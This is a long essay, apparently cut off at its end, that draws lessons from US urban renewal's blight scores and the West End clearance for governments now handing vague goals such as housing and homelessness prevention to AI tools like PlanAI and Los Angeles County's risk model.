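# Delegating vague public goals to AI, and the lessons of urban renewal

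## What does it mean to hand over a public goal without spelling it out?

Legislatures often set a public goal in general words and leave another body to work out what it requires. Urban renewal, the federally subsidised clearance and rebuilding of American city districts between 1949 and 1974, is a long and much-disputed case. Congress asked for decent homes, and local agencies decided which districts fell short, moved the residents and demolished the buildings. Governments have begun to pass parts of their planning and welfare work to AI systems. Some of the goals behind that work, such as building enough homes or preventing homelessness, are about as broad as the one Congress set in 1949.

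### The national goal and its gaps

In the *Housing Act of 1949*, the U.S. Congress declared that the nation's welfare required building enough housing to end a serious shortage, clearing "slums and blighted areas" and meeting, "as soon as feasible", the goal of "a decent home and a suitable living environment for every American family". Few people would object to that declaration, but an official who had to carry it out would soon face questions it does not answer.

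Title I of the Act, which covers slum clearance, ends with a list of definitions, some of them very exact. The "going Federal rate" of interest, for instance, is the annual rate on the government's most recent bonds with a maturity of ten years or more. Congress gave no such definition of a slum, a blighted area or a decent home, which left open which homes fail the test. The definition of a "redevelopment area" begins with "an area which is appropriate for development or redevelopment", but that phrase gives no way to tell which areas are appropriate.

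The Act is clearer about whose judgement counts. A city's governing body had to approve each redevelopment plan, and a federal administrator controlled the money. The local agency had to announce and hold a public hearing for residents of the area before it acquired any land, but that clause did not require the agency to change its plan because of what it heard.

Congress did consider one kind of loss, the loss of housing. Every contract for federal aid had to require a workable way to rehouse displaced families temporarily, as well as "decent, safe, and sanitary" dwellings equal in number to those families. The dwellings had to be affordable to the families, within reasonable reach of their jobs, and in areas "not generally less desirable" for utilities and for public and commercial facilities. On paper this standard is strict, but it covers the dwelling and its surroundings and leaves out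 the shopkeeper who loses a trade and the family that relied on its neighbors. It also includes no method for weighing such losses against a gain to the city as a whole.

The goal was to be met "as soon as feasible," which set no deadline that anyone could miss. Nineteen years later, the U.S. Congress affirmed the goal in the same words in the *Housing and Urban Development Act of 1968*. The section of the U.S. Code on *National housing goals* records a finding that the supply of housing was not growing fast enough to meet it.

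A public goal that isn't spelled out is an underspecified objective. It leaves open what counts as success, for whom, and what else may be harmed in pursuing it. For example, a night market and a row of office towers could both satisfy a mayor's request for "a livelier downtown", and the mayor hasn't mentioned the residents whose sleep the market could disturb.

### Why a legislature might want it vague

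These gaps are unlikely to be the result of careless drafting, because Congress set precise limits elsewhere in the Act. The Senate Committee on Banking and Currency listed several in its *Summary of Provisions of the National Housing Act of 1949*, including up to 810,000 additional units of low-rent public housing over six years and a construction cost of no more than $1,750 a room, with a fixed allowance for expensive areas.

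A vague goal is politically useful because people who disagree can all vote for it. The statement of policy that follows the 1949 goal reads like a list of the parties to a bargain. Private enterprise would meet as much of the need as it could, and government would help it meet more. Cities would get aid to clear slums and to house families the market did not reach, and farmers would get their own aid. President Truman covered much the same groups, from low-income families to cities to farmers, in the Truman Library's *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Housing Act of 1949*.

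The bargain was hard to reach. Public-housing bills passed the Senate in 1946 and 1948 but did not pass the House. The 1949 bill had a Republican sponsor, Robert Taft, and Democratic backers, and it passed the Senate by 57 votes to 13 and the House by 227 to 186. A clause requiring a set number of low-rent flats on each cleared acre would have forced a choice between builders and public-housing advocates, and the bill would probably have lost votes. The text cannot prove that its drafters left such a clause out for this reason, but it fits that explanation well.

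Another, more respectable argument for leaving the goal open is that cities differ, and a legislator in Washington knows little about a particular street in Cleveland or New Haven. The Senate committee described the projects as "locally initiated, locally planned, and locally managed", and a tight national definition of a decent home would have fit poorly with that. Whichever argument applied, leaving the goal open moved the disagreement from Congress to local agencies, which had to settle it each time they drew a line on a map.

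### From Congress to the cleared block

Economists and political scientists call the party that sets a task the principal, and the person, office or AI system that carries it out the agent. When a city council tells its parks department to make the parks safer, the council is the principal and the department is the agent. Urban renewal had a chain of principals and agents. Congress set the task for the Housing and Home Finance Agency, which funded local public agencies, which relied on private developers to build.

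The economic historians Collins and Shester (2011), in *Slum Clearance and Urban Renewal in the United States*, give the usual order of events:

1. A state passed a law that let a local public agency undertake renewal and use eminent domain, the power to take private property against payment.
2. The agency named an area that showed "blight" or signs of deterioration, often with the help of a survey that scored its buildings.
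3. It held public hearings and asked the local government, usually the city council, for approval.
4. It asked the federal agency for approval to plan the project in detail. The plan covered present and proposed land use, changes to streets and utilities, costs, and aid for the residents and businesses that would have to go.
5. With federal loans and grants in hand, it bought the land or took it, cleared it, and sold or leased it for redevelopment. Land commonly brought in less than the agency had spent on it, and Washington covered most of the loss.

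The Senate Committee on Banking and Currency explained that Title I funds could not pay for buildings on a cleared site, apart from temporary loans for schools and other public facilities on mostly open land. The developer had to follow the plan and start work "within a reasonable time". So although the goal was a home, Title I bought empty ground, and the home depended on what the developer later chose to build within the plan.

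An agency in this position cannot measure decency directly, so it needs a proxy measure, something countable that stands in for the goal. For example, the share of dilapidated dwellings in a district can stand in for bad living conditions. The 1950 census classed about 1.3 million dwellings in American metropolitan areas as dilapidated, according to Collins and Shester.

Agencies choose what to count partly based on what they can see. The political scientist James C. Scott used the word legibility for how easily an administration can see, count and compare something from a distance. A grid of numbered streets is more legible to a distant tax office than a tangle of courtyards that only the neighbours can name.

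Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or machines optimise it. If a city pays its road crews for each pothole they fill, the crews have an incentive to fill small, easy ones, and the count can rise while the worst roads stay as they were. This differs from choosing a poor proxy at the start, because the measure tracked the goal fairly well until people began working to it. The remedies also differ, since a better survey may fix a poor proxy without removing the incentive to game it.

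Both problems could easily arise in urban renewal. By the time new funding ended in 1974, local authorities had won federal support for more than 2,100 projects, with grants of roughly $53 billion in 2009 dollars. By June 1966, when the detailed figures end, agencies had cleared or intended to clear more than 400,000 housing units, which meant displacement (the forced move of residents or businesses because of a public project) for over 300,000 families. The original Act emphasised clearance and mainly residential redevelopment, but later amendments added rehabilitation and made exceptions for projects such as hospital and university expansions. The national goal was loose enough to cover all of these uses without being changed. Collins and Shester note that the programme began with fairly broad political support but lost it over time, as the burden on displaced people and its perceived unfairness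 became harder to defend.

### How much governments now hand to AI systems

An AI system can take over a small or large part of a public task. It may summarise material for an official, recommend a decision, allocate a scarce good by ranking the people waiting for it, or act on its own. Governments were using AI in all of these ways in 2025 and 2026.

English councils use AI to summarise public replies to their draft local plans, which set out what may be built where. Councils must consult the public on these drafts, and officers then have to read the replies. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a post on MHCLG Digital, the digital planning blog of England's housing ministry, describes PlanAI, a tool from the Greater Cambridge planning service and the University of Liverpool. In a first trial, PlanAI cut the analysis from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, though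 some later users spent two to three weeks redacting and formatting the replies and rerunning the tool until its output was usable. The ministry stresses that the tool gives no advice and does not weigh one view against another.

That is true in a formal sense, but summarising already involves some judgement. Some of PlanAI's early reports on themes did not distinguish issues that many people had raised from those that few had, until the teams adjusted the model. Officers in Greenwich, who had 3,000 comments from 600 respondents, found that PlanAI had filed some under the wrong policy. A councillor who read only such a summary would get a skewed idea of what residents wanted, even though no one had recommended anything. In Greater Cambridge, respondents could refuse the AI summary and have an officer read their reply instead, and about 5% did.

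A second English tool goes further by making recommendations. In June 2026 the UK government, in *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, announced tests in Barnet, Camden and Dorset of a prototype for householder applications, the loft conversions and extensions that make up nearly 70% of planning applications. The prototype sorts and summarises the applications and gives the planning officer an initial assessment, which a qualified officer must review and approve before any decision. By the autumn Google DeepMind, which helped build the prototype, was calling what appears to be the same tool PlanAssist. Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, say it cuts assessment time by up to 58%, and GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) reported an expansion to 12 more councils. According to *AI planning tools rolled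 out across London boroughs* (2026), a London Assembly committee is investigating the use of AI in planning in the capital.

The officer still makes the final decision here. How much that matters depends on how often officers depart from the draft they are given, which time saved does not measure. Time saved is an easily counted proxy for a planning system that makes good decisions and gets homes built.

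Los Angeles County wants to help people before they lose their homes but cannot call everyone at risk, so it uses a predictive model to help choose whom to contact. The model draws on residents' emergency room visits, jail stays, use of food assistance and other records, as PBS SoCal explained in *Los Angeles County is testing AI's ability to prevent homelessness*. The California Policy Lab, a university research centre, sends the county anonymised lists of high-risk people, ranked by risk. County staff match the records to names, check who is still eligible and pick half at random to contact, according to Smart Cities Dive. The Los Angeles Times, in *Preventing homelessness, a statistical art to predict and measure the unknown* (2025), described a woman who got a call offering her $6,000 and help through her "crisis". The offer sounded to her like a scam, and she could not think how anyone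 knew she was in a crisis.

The early results look good. In *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit*, the California Policy Lab compared 335 people who enrolled during the pilot with 1,285 who were on the high-risk list but did not enrol. After the lab adjusted for other differences, use of street outreach or interim housing over 18 months was 71% lower among those who enrolled. The lab leaves open whether the programme caused this, because people who accept such an offer may differ from those who do not. A randomised trial should give a firmer answer in 2027. The outcome is again a proxy, since it does not count a person who sleeps in a car and never meets an outreach team.

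Ukraine's Diia.AI is an AI assistant that carries out tasks for users in the state's online services portal and, since May 2026, in its mobile app. When a user writes that they need a residency certificate, the assistant produces it within minutes, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine reported in *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). For an income certificate, it fills in the data and sends the document itself, according to the ministry's *A year of AI-driven transformation*. The OECD singles out this step as the key innovation because the assistant completes the task in the conversation, while an ordinary chatbot would send the user to another page. Diia.AI was still in public beta in May.

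Diia.AI has the most freedom to act of these systems and also the narrowest task. A residency certificate is either correct or not, and the citizen who asked for it can usually tell. Preventing homelessness is a much vaguer goal, and in Los Angeles people still have to act on the model's list before any money is spent. How far a system may act is separate from how well its goal is specified, and a government can be cautious about either. The local agencies of 1949 had a goal as vague as any of these, and they also had the power to take the land and clear it.

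## How did planners turn "a decent home" into a score?

Before a local agency could clear a district, it had to call the district a slum or blighted, but Congress had given it no test for either. The American Public Health Association, the professional body for health officers, had already developed one in the 1940s, which involved inspecting homes and giving them penalty points for their faults. Some cities adopted this method, and others used cheaper scores of their own. A blight score is the total of such points for a building or a whole district.

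### From health principles to penalty points

In 1937 the association set up a Committee on the Hygiene of Housing, organised by Charles-Edward Winslow, who had founded Yale's public health department. A year later the committee published thirty principles of healthful housing. They covered physical needs such as clean air, psychological needs, and protection against contagion and accidents. The committee then attached measurable standards to the principles, such as an air change of 10 cubic feet per person per minute for clean air. By 1950 there were also standards for floor space, starting at 400 square feet for one person and 750 for two.

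Inspectors could not test a whole district against thirty principles, because many of the checks would have needed professional staff, elaborate equipment and long observation, as Twichell and Solow explained in *An Appraisal Technique for Urban Problem Areas* (1942), a report for the subcommittee that designed the survey. The subcommittee settled on a short list of "index facts", each chosen as a proxy for a larger set of conditions. One was whether a household had a private indoor flush toilet. Inspectors recorded this partly because toilets matter to health, and partly because the subcommittee assumed that a home without one was likely to be unhygienic in other ways.

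A home that met the standard on an item got no points for it. An unsafe water supply added 30 points, the most for any single fault, and minor faults added 1 or 2. A clerk added up the points and put the building in one of five grades, from A for good to E for bad. The association's 1945 manual, which Craghead quotes, described grade C as mediocre districts where one could expect extensive blight, and grade E as "thoroughgoing slums". Clerks put the results on punch cards, which let them sort the buildings quickly by any fault. Planners mapped the results block by block.

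The subcommittee kept separate subtotals for the physical condition of the building and for how people lived in it, including crowding and the services the landlord supplied. This helped in choosing a remedy. A family of eight in a sound two-room flat needs a bigger flat, and demolishing the building wouldn't help them.

### Why the inspector did not do the scoring

The inspector who visited a home only filled in a form. An office clerk, who didn't need to have seen the building, worked out the score. Twichell and Solow thought that assigning ratings would complicate the inspectors' work and influence their attitudes. They wanted different inspectors to record the same facts about the same home, so that a city could compare streets. They therefore included only items they could measure or define exactly.

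An early failure had shown the subcommittee the danger of leaving more to inspectors' judgement. It tested the method in three Connecticut cities, on a slum block, a run-down central district of 849 dwellings, and a sample of 100 low-rent homes spread across a city. At first it used a question from an earlier federal survey, for which the inspector decided whether a building was in good condition, needed minor repairs, needed major repairs or was unfit for use. Inspectors reported that 77% of homes on the slum block needed major repairs, compared with 33% in the central district and only 3% in the low-rent sample. A recheck showed that the 3% figure was far too low. The subcommittee replaced the question with one about particular signs of deterioration, such as a hole in a floor.

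This took judgement out of the inspection, but people had still chosen the items and decided how many points each was worth. Twichell and Solow called the weights tentative. They kept the rating form separate from the inspector's form so that cities could change the weights to suit their region or as they learned more.

Twichell and Solow were also cautious about what a total meant, though perhaps not cautious enough. The slum block had a median of 71 points for physical condition, and another block in the same city had a median of 53. The local housing authority demolished both. From these two cases, they suggested a rough line at 50 points, above which a group of homes was probably beyond rehabilitation. They added that this was too simple, but they had a fair argument for the line, since a home seldom reached 50 without several basic faults at once, such as extreme decay and almost no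 sanitary facilities. However, they had based it on what a clearance agency had already decided to clear. A score above 50 therefore showed that a block resembled demolished blocks, which is weaker evidence than a record of illness or injury among its residents.

*Measuring the Effect of Housing Quality Interventions* (2017) describes a later score, the UK's Housing Health and Safety Rating System, which took ten years to develop. Its designers matched surveys of housing conditions with hospital, doctors' and death records, and identified 29 potential hazards. The system rates the harm a defect could do to the occupants, whereas older methods rated the defect itself.

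Members of the American committee also worried about fixed standards. Some feared that designers would come to treat minimum room sizes as settled and then build them into permanent buildings, and Winslow thought that rigid standards could hold back progress. In the second part of the 1942 report, Twichell, Emery and Solow declined to set a national line below which a home was unfit. They wanted each city to set its own, based on the faults common there and on what it could realistically enforce. They also proposed that a city close or demolish homes below its line only as fast as it could rehouse the families.

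The sample photographs in the 1945 manual let some judgement back into the scoring. They illustrated grades B to E, and as Craghead points out, they show differences of class more than stages of decay. Grade B is a set of stately houses, grade E is tenements and shopfronts, and little damage is visible in any of them. An inspector who learned from these photographs could easily have come to see a working-class street with shops as a slum before checking its plumbing.

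### What the surveys brought to light

Even so, the method was a clear improvement on what most cities had been doing. Housing inspectors usually responded to complaints, so a bad building could go unnoticed for years if its tenants kept quiet. According to Twichell and colleagues, enforcement was also patchy because cities had few empty homes for the people they would have to move, courts were reluctant to act against owners, and nobody had a reasonably precise measure of how bad a building was. Surveying every home in a district provided such a measure and meant that inspections no longer depended on complaints.

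The surveys found serious hazards. On the slum block, 78% of the homes had no bath or shower on the premises, and half reported rats or other pests. In the central district, the worst buildings were tenements with a business on the premises. More than half of these needed major repairs or were beyond repair, and more than half of the homes in them had rats. Only 5% of the low-rent sample lived in basements, but across that city's low-rent districts this would have been about 300 homes. The health department in the central district's city began several of the recommended measures before the survey ended.

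The most striking result was the gap between Black and white families' homes. Black families lived in about 30% of the homes in the central district, mixed in among white families, so a map of average scores would not have shown the difference. When the subcommittee separated the scores by race, the median for physical condition was 67 penalty points for Black families' homes and 34 for white families' homes. The gap remained among families who paid similar rent, with medians of 63 and 24 at $20 to $25 a month. Black families were paying more for the same quality of housing, so rents across the district bore little relation to the condition of the homes.

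The subcommittee had recorded rent and income but left them out of the score, and this result supports that choice. If it had counted low rent as a fault, it would have added penalty points to a white family's sound, cheap flat but not to a Black family's dilapidated, expensive one. Twichell and colleagues concluded that the district's Black families needed new public housing or some other truly low-rent scheme. A city could also use the same scores to choose buildings to demolish, and the subcommittee thought 80% of these families might be living in homes that only demolition could remedy.

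### Portland's score from existing records

Milwaukee adopted the method in 1945, and several other large cities followed. In Boston, it rated most West End housing as beyond rehabilitation. But house-to-house surveys were complicated and expensive, and Craghead found that cities often heavily simplified the association's standards or ignored them.

*A Portland Residential Blight Analysis*, by the Portland City Planning Commission and Portland Development Commission, used a score that took less work to produce. The document is undated but uses information from as late as 1959. Staff of the two commissions wanted a quick first survey of the whole city, partly to estimate how long a possible renewal programme would take. They scored each of Portland's 61 census tracts, the small areas for which the census reports local figures, from records they could get without a new survey of homes. The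 analysis was a working document for their own use, and a high score did not by itself require any clearance.

The staff started with 48 possible indices, most of them collected from other cities. They hoped a long list would help them avoid picking indices that merely confirmed what they already thought about certain neighbourhoods. They judged 22 of the 48 useful as signs of blight, but kept only the 12 for which they could find the information and convert it to a common unit of land, such as the census tract, in a reasonable time. The other ten may have been better or worse measures of a decent home, but the staff dropped them because the figures were hard to get or convert.

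The planners cut three more measures after a second look. They sensibly dropped traffic accidents, which were concentrated on main through roads and revealed little about the streets where people lived, and renting, which was common in stable, high-quality apartment districts as well as poor areas. They also dropped the tuberculosis rate, the only measure of illness among the last twelve. Cases were concentrated in one small area and the rate was almost uniform elsewhere, so it could not separate the other tracts by degree of blight. That is a good reason to leave the rate out of a ranking of 61 tracts, but not out of a search for places where housing may be making people ill.

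Nine indices remained. The table shows the maximum points for each, along with the scores of two tracts that had nearly equal totals.

| Index | What raised the penalty | Maximum | Tract 2 | Tract 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilapidation | More dwellings classed as dilapidated | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Age | More dwellings built before 1920 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| House value | More one-family houses worth under $5,000 | 17.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
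| Land-use mixture | More shops and industry among homes | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Park area | Fewer acres of park per 1,000 people | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Crime | More crimes per 1,000 people | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Rent | More rentals under $40 a month | 12.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Family income | More families on under $3,000 a year | 12.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Crowding | More dwellings with over one person per room | 7.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
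| Total | | 120 | 44.5 | 42.5 |

Low house values, low rents and low incomes together accounted for 42.5 of the 120 points, more than a third. The public health subcommittee had left rent and income out of its score, and Craghead notes that it left out property value too. Portland's staff reasoned that a house's price reflected its condition and surroundings, that rent reflected location and structure, and that poor families usually could not afford upkeep. These are plausible as rough tendencies, but a low rent also makes a home affordable to a poor family, and the score counted it only as a fault.

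### Two tracts, two points apart

In tract 39, fewer than 2.5% of the dwellings were dilapidated and fewer than 23% dated from before 1920, so the tract got no points for either. It got 28 of its 42.5 points because its houses were cheap, its rents were low and many of its families had modest incomes. Tract 2 got 14 points for dilapidation and age, and 18 for low house values, rents and incomes. The two tracts' total scores were nearly tied, but without the points for value, rent and income, tract 2 scores 26.5 and tract 39 scores 14.5.

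Tract 39 also got the full 7.5 points for crowding, which is a real problem for residents. A wartime housing project might explain why the tract's homes were fairly new, sound, cheap and crowded. The staff knew that several such projects were still in use, and that rent controls were in force, when the census recorded rents in 1950. The research needed to correct for these would have taken too long, so they lowered the weight of the rent index instead. They did not list the tracts that contained the projects, so this explanation for tract 39 is only a guess.

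The choice of indices made less difference at the top of the ranking. Of the eight tracts that scored more than 100 points, seven got the full 20 for dilapidation and the other got 16. If the census-takers judged the buildings correctly, Portland's worst-scoring tracts were therefore dilapidated as well as cheap. The money measures affected the order more in the middle of the ranking, where the case for calling a tract blighted was less obvious.

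The score also depended on where the staff set the cut-offs. The Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, had told them that it generally considered houses worth less than $7,000 in 1959 to be poor loan risks. The staff had only 1950 values, so they set the line at $5,000, "rather arbitrarily" in their own words. A judgement about loan risk thus became part of a measure of bad housing. This could be circular, since lenders can cause decay. Craghead describes how lenders used federal risk maps from the 1930s to decide where to refuse mortgages, which left owners in areas marked as risky with less money for repairs. For income, the staff set the line at $3,000 because the city's average was $3,051, so a family earning only slightly less than the average counted towards its district's blight.

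The weights combined how much a condition mattered with how far the staff trusted the figures. Crowding got only 7.5 points because rooms vary in size, and crime got 10 because police records show where an offence took place, not where the offender lives. Being careful with weak data is reasonable, but a reader who saw only the totals might conclude that Portland thought a cheap house more than twice as bad as an overcrowded one.

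The two most heavily weighted indices were also less objective than the staff believed. The staff gave dilapidation 20 points partly for its "lack of bias". But a few years later, the planning commission reviewed the 1960 census and found that the housing condition rating was the only item that depended partly on the subjective judgement of several hundred enumerators. The Connecticut surveys had the same problem in the 1940s.

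Planners set the maximum penalty for land-use mixture at 20 points because they considered it directly relevant to blight and relatively free from prejudice. In practice, three staff members each gave every tract a penalty based on land-use maps, and the staff used the average. An "orderly pattern" with clearly defined residential areas scored 0, and a "completely disordered" one scored 20. Averaging reduces the effect of one person's opinion but not of an opinion all three share, and planners of the time generally disliked shops and workshops among homes. That dislike had some basis, as Connecticut's rat-infested mixed-use tenements show. But the penalty applied to the mixture itself, so even a well-kept grocer's below a well-kept flat could count against a district.

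The scale was relative as well. For each index, the staff chose six ranges that split the tracts into groups of roughly ten, so about ten tracts would get the top penalty however good or bad Portland's housing was overall. If every home had improved equally and the staff had redrawn the ranges, the ranking would have been the same. An agency can use such a score to decide where to look first, but not to show that any district falls below a decent standard. The staff still described the tracts in the top third of the scores as "generally blighted".

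Three downtown tracts had no single-family houses in the census figures, so they had no house values to score. The staff still gave them penalty points for low house values, in proportion to their scores on the other eight indices. Tract 54 had 98% of the possible points on those eight, so it got 17 of the 17.5 points for low house values.

### Checking the score

Nearly all of these weaknesses are visible because the Portland City Planning Commission and Portland Development Commission set out their reasons, cut-offs and results for each tract. Anyone with the document can recalculate the scores and find, for instance, that the table of crime penalties runs from 0 to 5, while the stated maximum and the highest actual tract scores are both 10. An official who declared a neighbourhood blighted after driving through it would have left nothing comparable to check. The staff also knew that one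 bad pocket could raise the score of a whole tract, so they added a map with dots for individual blocks where at least 20% of dwellings were dilapidated or the average house was worth less than $5,000.

The city later compared a score with the buildings themselves. The Portland City Planning Commission's *Techniques for Measuring Blight* (1965) describes a new system based on the county's property tax records, which trained assessors compiled to uniform standards and usually kept up to date. The commission checked the ratings for houses in nine areas, some of which city inspectors had recently surveyed house by house. It found only one building that rated poorly but appeared to be in good condition, and its owner had made extensive improvements since the last assessment. This is encouraging, though the commission did not say how many buildings it checked. It also advised the city not to rely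 on the ratings after 1970, because conditions would change and the assessors were constantly improving their methods.

Much of a house's score in the new system still depended on money. The commission rated a house partly on its depreciated value as a share of what it would cost to rebuild, and partly on the rebuilding cost itself, which it took as a sign of good workmanship and materials. If two houses had each lost half their value to age and wear, the commission's tables would rate one that cost $5,000 to rebuild as "poor" and one that cost $25,000 as "good".

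## What did the score miss in the districts that were cleared?

Boston's West End is one of the best-documented districts that an American city scored, condemned and demolished. A research team from neighboring Massachusetts General Hospital began studying the residents before the city moved them out. The team's work shows what people valued in a place where inspectors had rated most of the homes substandard.

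*Relocation* (Gottsche, 1960), a master's thesis in city planning at MIT, describes the West End. The project covered 48 acres, with 315 businesses and 3,671 dwellings, mostly in rows of walk-up buildings three to five storeys high. About 12,000 people lived there in 1950. Italians were the largest group, and many other residents were Jewish, Polish, Irish or Ukrainian. For a century the district had taken in families making their first move out of the North End, where immigrants usually settled on arrival.

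### From the survey to the towers

In 1950 Boston's planners listed the West End among 15 areas most in need of redevelopment, and in 1952 the city chose it for a project. Mayor John Hynes announced the plan on April 11, 1953, according to The West End Museum's *Population and Housing Trends in the Post-Renewal West End*. In a pamphlet that year, the Boston Housing Authority admitted that the West End was "not our worst residential area", but thought it had the best chance of becoming a modern neighbourhood because it was close to the river and good transport.

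To qualify for federal aid, the authority still had to show that the area was a slum or blighted. In April 1955 it surveyed the homes using the American Public Health Association's penalty points. It rated 63.5% of them substandard, which meant at least 90 points and two or more basic deficiencies. It rated 15.5% marginal and 21% standard. Earlier reports had already called most of the housing substandard, but these scores came three years after the city picked the district, so they could only help justify the choice.

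The association's method also covered a district's surroundings. The authority skipped this part and wrote that environmental conditions "were not scored as the area was uniformly bad". Gottsche objected that this ignored everything good about the West End as a place to live. The city then cleared almost everything, including the 771 dwellings that met the standard.

In its pamphlet, the authority had promised to rehouse every displaced family at a rent the family could afford, and told residents that otherwise there could be "no project". Its tentative plan for the site included low- or middle-rent housing, high-rent housing, and some older buildings to keep or repair. By 1960 only the high-rent housing was left in the plan, and Gottsche found that the press had given this change little coverage. The new scheme had 2,400 luxury flats, according to *The Old Neighborhood*, Commentary's review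 of a book about the district by the sociologist Herbert Gans. Most of the old residents could not afford to live in the new towers.

On April 23, 1958, the Boston Redevelopment Authority, which by then ran the project, took legal title to the whole area at once, although the relocation plan had set out seven stages over almost five years. Historians usually put the number of displaced families at about 2,700. Gottsche's figure, from the relocation office, is 2,555 households, including people living alone. Neither number includes the many who had left during eight years of uncertainty, when the vacancy rate rose from 5% to 38%. Gottsche could not tell how many of them had left because of the project, and hardly anyone had recorded what housing they found.

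The authority expected about two-thirds of the families to be eligible for public housing. Gottsche traced 1,230 families of two or more people who moved into rented homes. Only 11% went into public housing, while three-quarters themselves found a private flat.

Officials judged these new homes much less strictly than the old ones. Relocation workers had a card for marking "yes" or "no" on adequate repair and a suitable environment, with no points and no written method for deciding. They generally ignored the environment question, and they did not fill in a card at all for most families who found their own flats. The authority counted about 40 families in substandard homes. Gottsche inspected the outside of 81 private buildings in eight areas where low-income families had settled, and judged that 43 needed major rehabilitation or demolition. The most common destination was a run-down area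 next to the project, where 14 of the 33 buildings he sampled stood on land the city wanted for another renewal scheme.

The authority had no legal duty to rehouse people who lived alone, about a third of the households, or to find new premises for businesses. It had records for about 250 businesses, of which some 50 closed and another 50 could not be traced. Nobody in the city government could say how much closer the West Enders had come to the "decent home" of the 1949 Act, because there were no comparable scores for their old and new homes.

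### Lindemann's study

Erich Lindemann, the hospital's chief of psychiatry, had studied grief among survivors of a 1942 nightclub fire in Boston. *Remembering the West End* (Ramsden and Smith, 2017) explains that he saw the clearance as a chance to observe a crisis affecting a whole community at once. With money from the National Institute of Mental Health, his team surveyed residents before and after they moved. It also held group interviews, clinical interviews and joint interviews with husbands and wives. According to The West End Museum's *Herbert Gans*, Gans lived in the district from October 1957 to May 1958 and kept a diary of what he saw.

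Lindemann wanted to know which families would suffer and which would benefit, so he did not assume that the move would do harm. He also kept the project out of politics, partly because many of his hospital colleagues supported the redevelopment. When Gans suggested sending a draft paper critical of the plans to residents and federal officials, Lindemann refused.

In 1961 the psychologist Marc Fried, who directed the research, and his colleague Peggy Gleicher reported that most of those they interviewed had liked living in the West End before the move. Their friends and relatives were close by, and they felt at home in the area as a whole. Fried thought that West Enders saw the street as part of home, without the clear line that middle-class people drew between the two.

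Slater's *Grieving for a Lost Home, Revisited* summarises the findings on grief that Fried published in 1963. Fried's survey of nearly 600 displaced residents included a question about how they had felt when they saw or heard that their building had been torn down. Of those who had earlier said they liked the West End, 73% showed severe grief, as did 34% of those who had been ambivalent about it or disliked it. According to The West End Museum's *Marc Fried and the Human Cost of Urban Renewal*, one woman compared herself to a plant that dies when someone tears up its roots. The minority who welcomed the move tended to have higher-status jobs than their neighbours.

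The 73% figure may be too high for the district as a whole, because about a third of the population had left before the city took the land, and the people who stayed may have been more attached to the place. The figures also do not show how much similar families would have grieved after moving by choice. Still, residents who said they liked the West End before they lost it were twice as likely to grieve severely, which is hard to explain by the inconvenience of moving alone.

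Chester Hartman, who studied the families' housing for the same project, reported in 1964 that their median rent had risen from $41 to $71 a month. *Current Research Relating to Relocation of Families and Businesses*, a review by George Hartman of the federal Bureau of Public Roads, summarizes Chester Hartman's other findings. Housing quality improved overall, though some groups gained much more than others. Overcrowding hardly changed, and families spent a larger share of their income on housing. An agency that looked only at the condition of the homes could have called this a success. Chester Hartman tentatively concluded that losing familiar people and places might be far more serious than any change in housing.

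### A slum or a low-rent district?

In *The Urban Villagers* (1962), Gans argued that planners had confused slums with low-rent districts, and that the West End was a low-rent district. He thought planners should call an area a slum only if they could show that it harmed its residents or the wider city. A low-rent district might have old, cramped buildings that a middle-class visitor would dislike, but it did no such harm and gave people somewhere cheap to live.

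Gans called the district a run-down area where people struggled with low incomes and poor education, yet he still found it "by and large, a good place to live". He thought most of the buildings were old but sound, and that there was little crime. Relocation workers who went inside were surprised to find about 40% of the flats clean and well maintained. But Gans also thought, as Commentary notes, that the residents' circles of friends and relatives demanded more conformity than any suburb. Friends would disapprove of a man who saved money for himself instead of entertaining them.

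Under Gans's distinction, planners must prove harm, and Boston's evidence of harm was thin. The housing authority cited 23 active cases of tuberculosis and ten deaths as symptoms of blight. Those numbers mean little without the rate in the rest of Boston, or some reason to think the buildings were responsible. Gans's own evidence was also limited. Living in the district for eight months helped him learn about friendship there, but it was a poor way to find out whether damp walls were damaging people's lungs. His case against clearing the whole district is much stronger than his case against repairing or replacing its worst buildings.

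### What the inspectors' form left out

Nothing good about a home could offset its penalty points. Even an accurate inspection would therefore have missed much of what West Enders lost.

Many residents had relatives in the next flat or building, and some adult children had moved back to the district to be near their families. The inspection form described one home at a time, so an inspector who visited a mother's flat and then her daughter's would have recorded the plumbing in each, but not the value of living near each other.

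Rents in the West End were among the lowest in the city. Some landlords let a tenant who had lost a job pay late, or charged less in return for work as a janitor. These arrangements depended on the landlord knowing the tenant, so a family lost them when it moved. The federal renewal manual listed low average rents among the symptoms of blight, so an agency could use one of the neighborhood's main attractions as a reason to clear it.

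The shops provided jobs and places to meet as well as groceries. In a passage Slater quotes, Chester Hartman later wrote that elderly tenants displaced in San Francisco could also lose a place to get credit when they lost a local shop. Shopkeepers who sell on credit need to know who will pay them back, so a displaced customer has to earn that trust again somewhere else. A land-use survey would show only whether there was a shop nearby.

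Gottsche found in the relocation files that perhaps 75 to 100 households had someone receiving weekly outpatient care at Massachusetts General, and that hospital staff visited patients who could not make the trip. For these families, a sound flat across the city could be worse than a shabby one near the hospital.

A sense of place is the hardest loss to record on a form. Fried wrote about the familiar streets, faces at the window and people walking by that together made residents feel they belonged. An inspector would have needed to know the district as residents did to notice any of this.

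Officials could have learned about most of these things by asking, as Lindemann's interviewers did. For its relocation plan, the housing authority sampled a tenth of the families and recorded their size, income and race, but Gottsche found no sign that it had assessed what sort of housing they wanted. Even if the authority had asked, it would have had to decide how many penalty points having a grandmother next door should offset, and neither the federal Act nor the association's method had a rule for this.

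### Pittsburgh's Lower Hill

The West End was almost entirely white, but in Pittsburgh's Lower Hill, a mostly Black district beside the city centre, race made the losses worse. Clearance there began in 1956 and displaced about 8,000 residents and 400 businesses. The city built a domed arena on part of the land and surrounded it with car parks.

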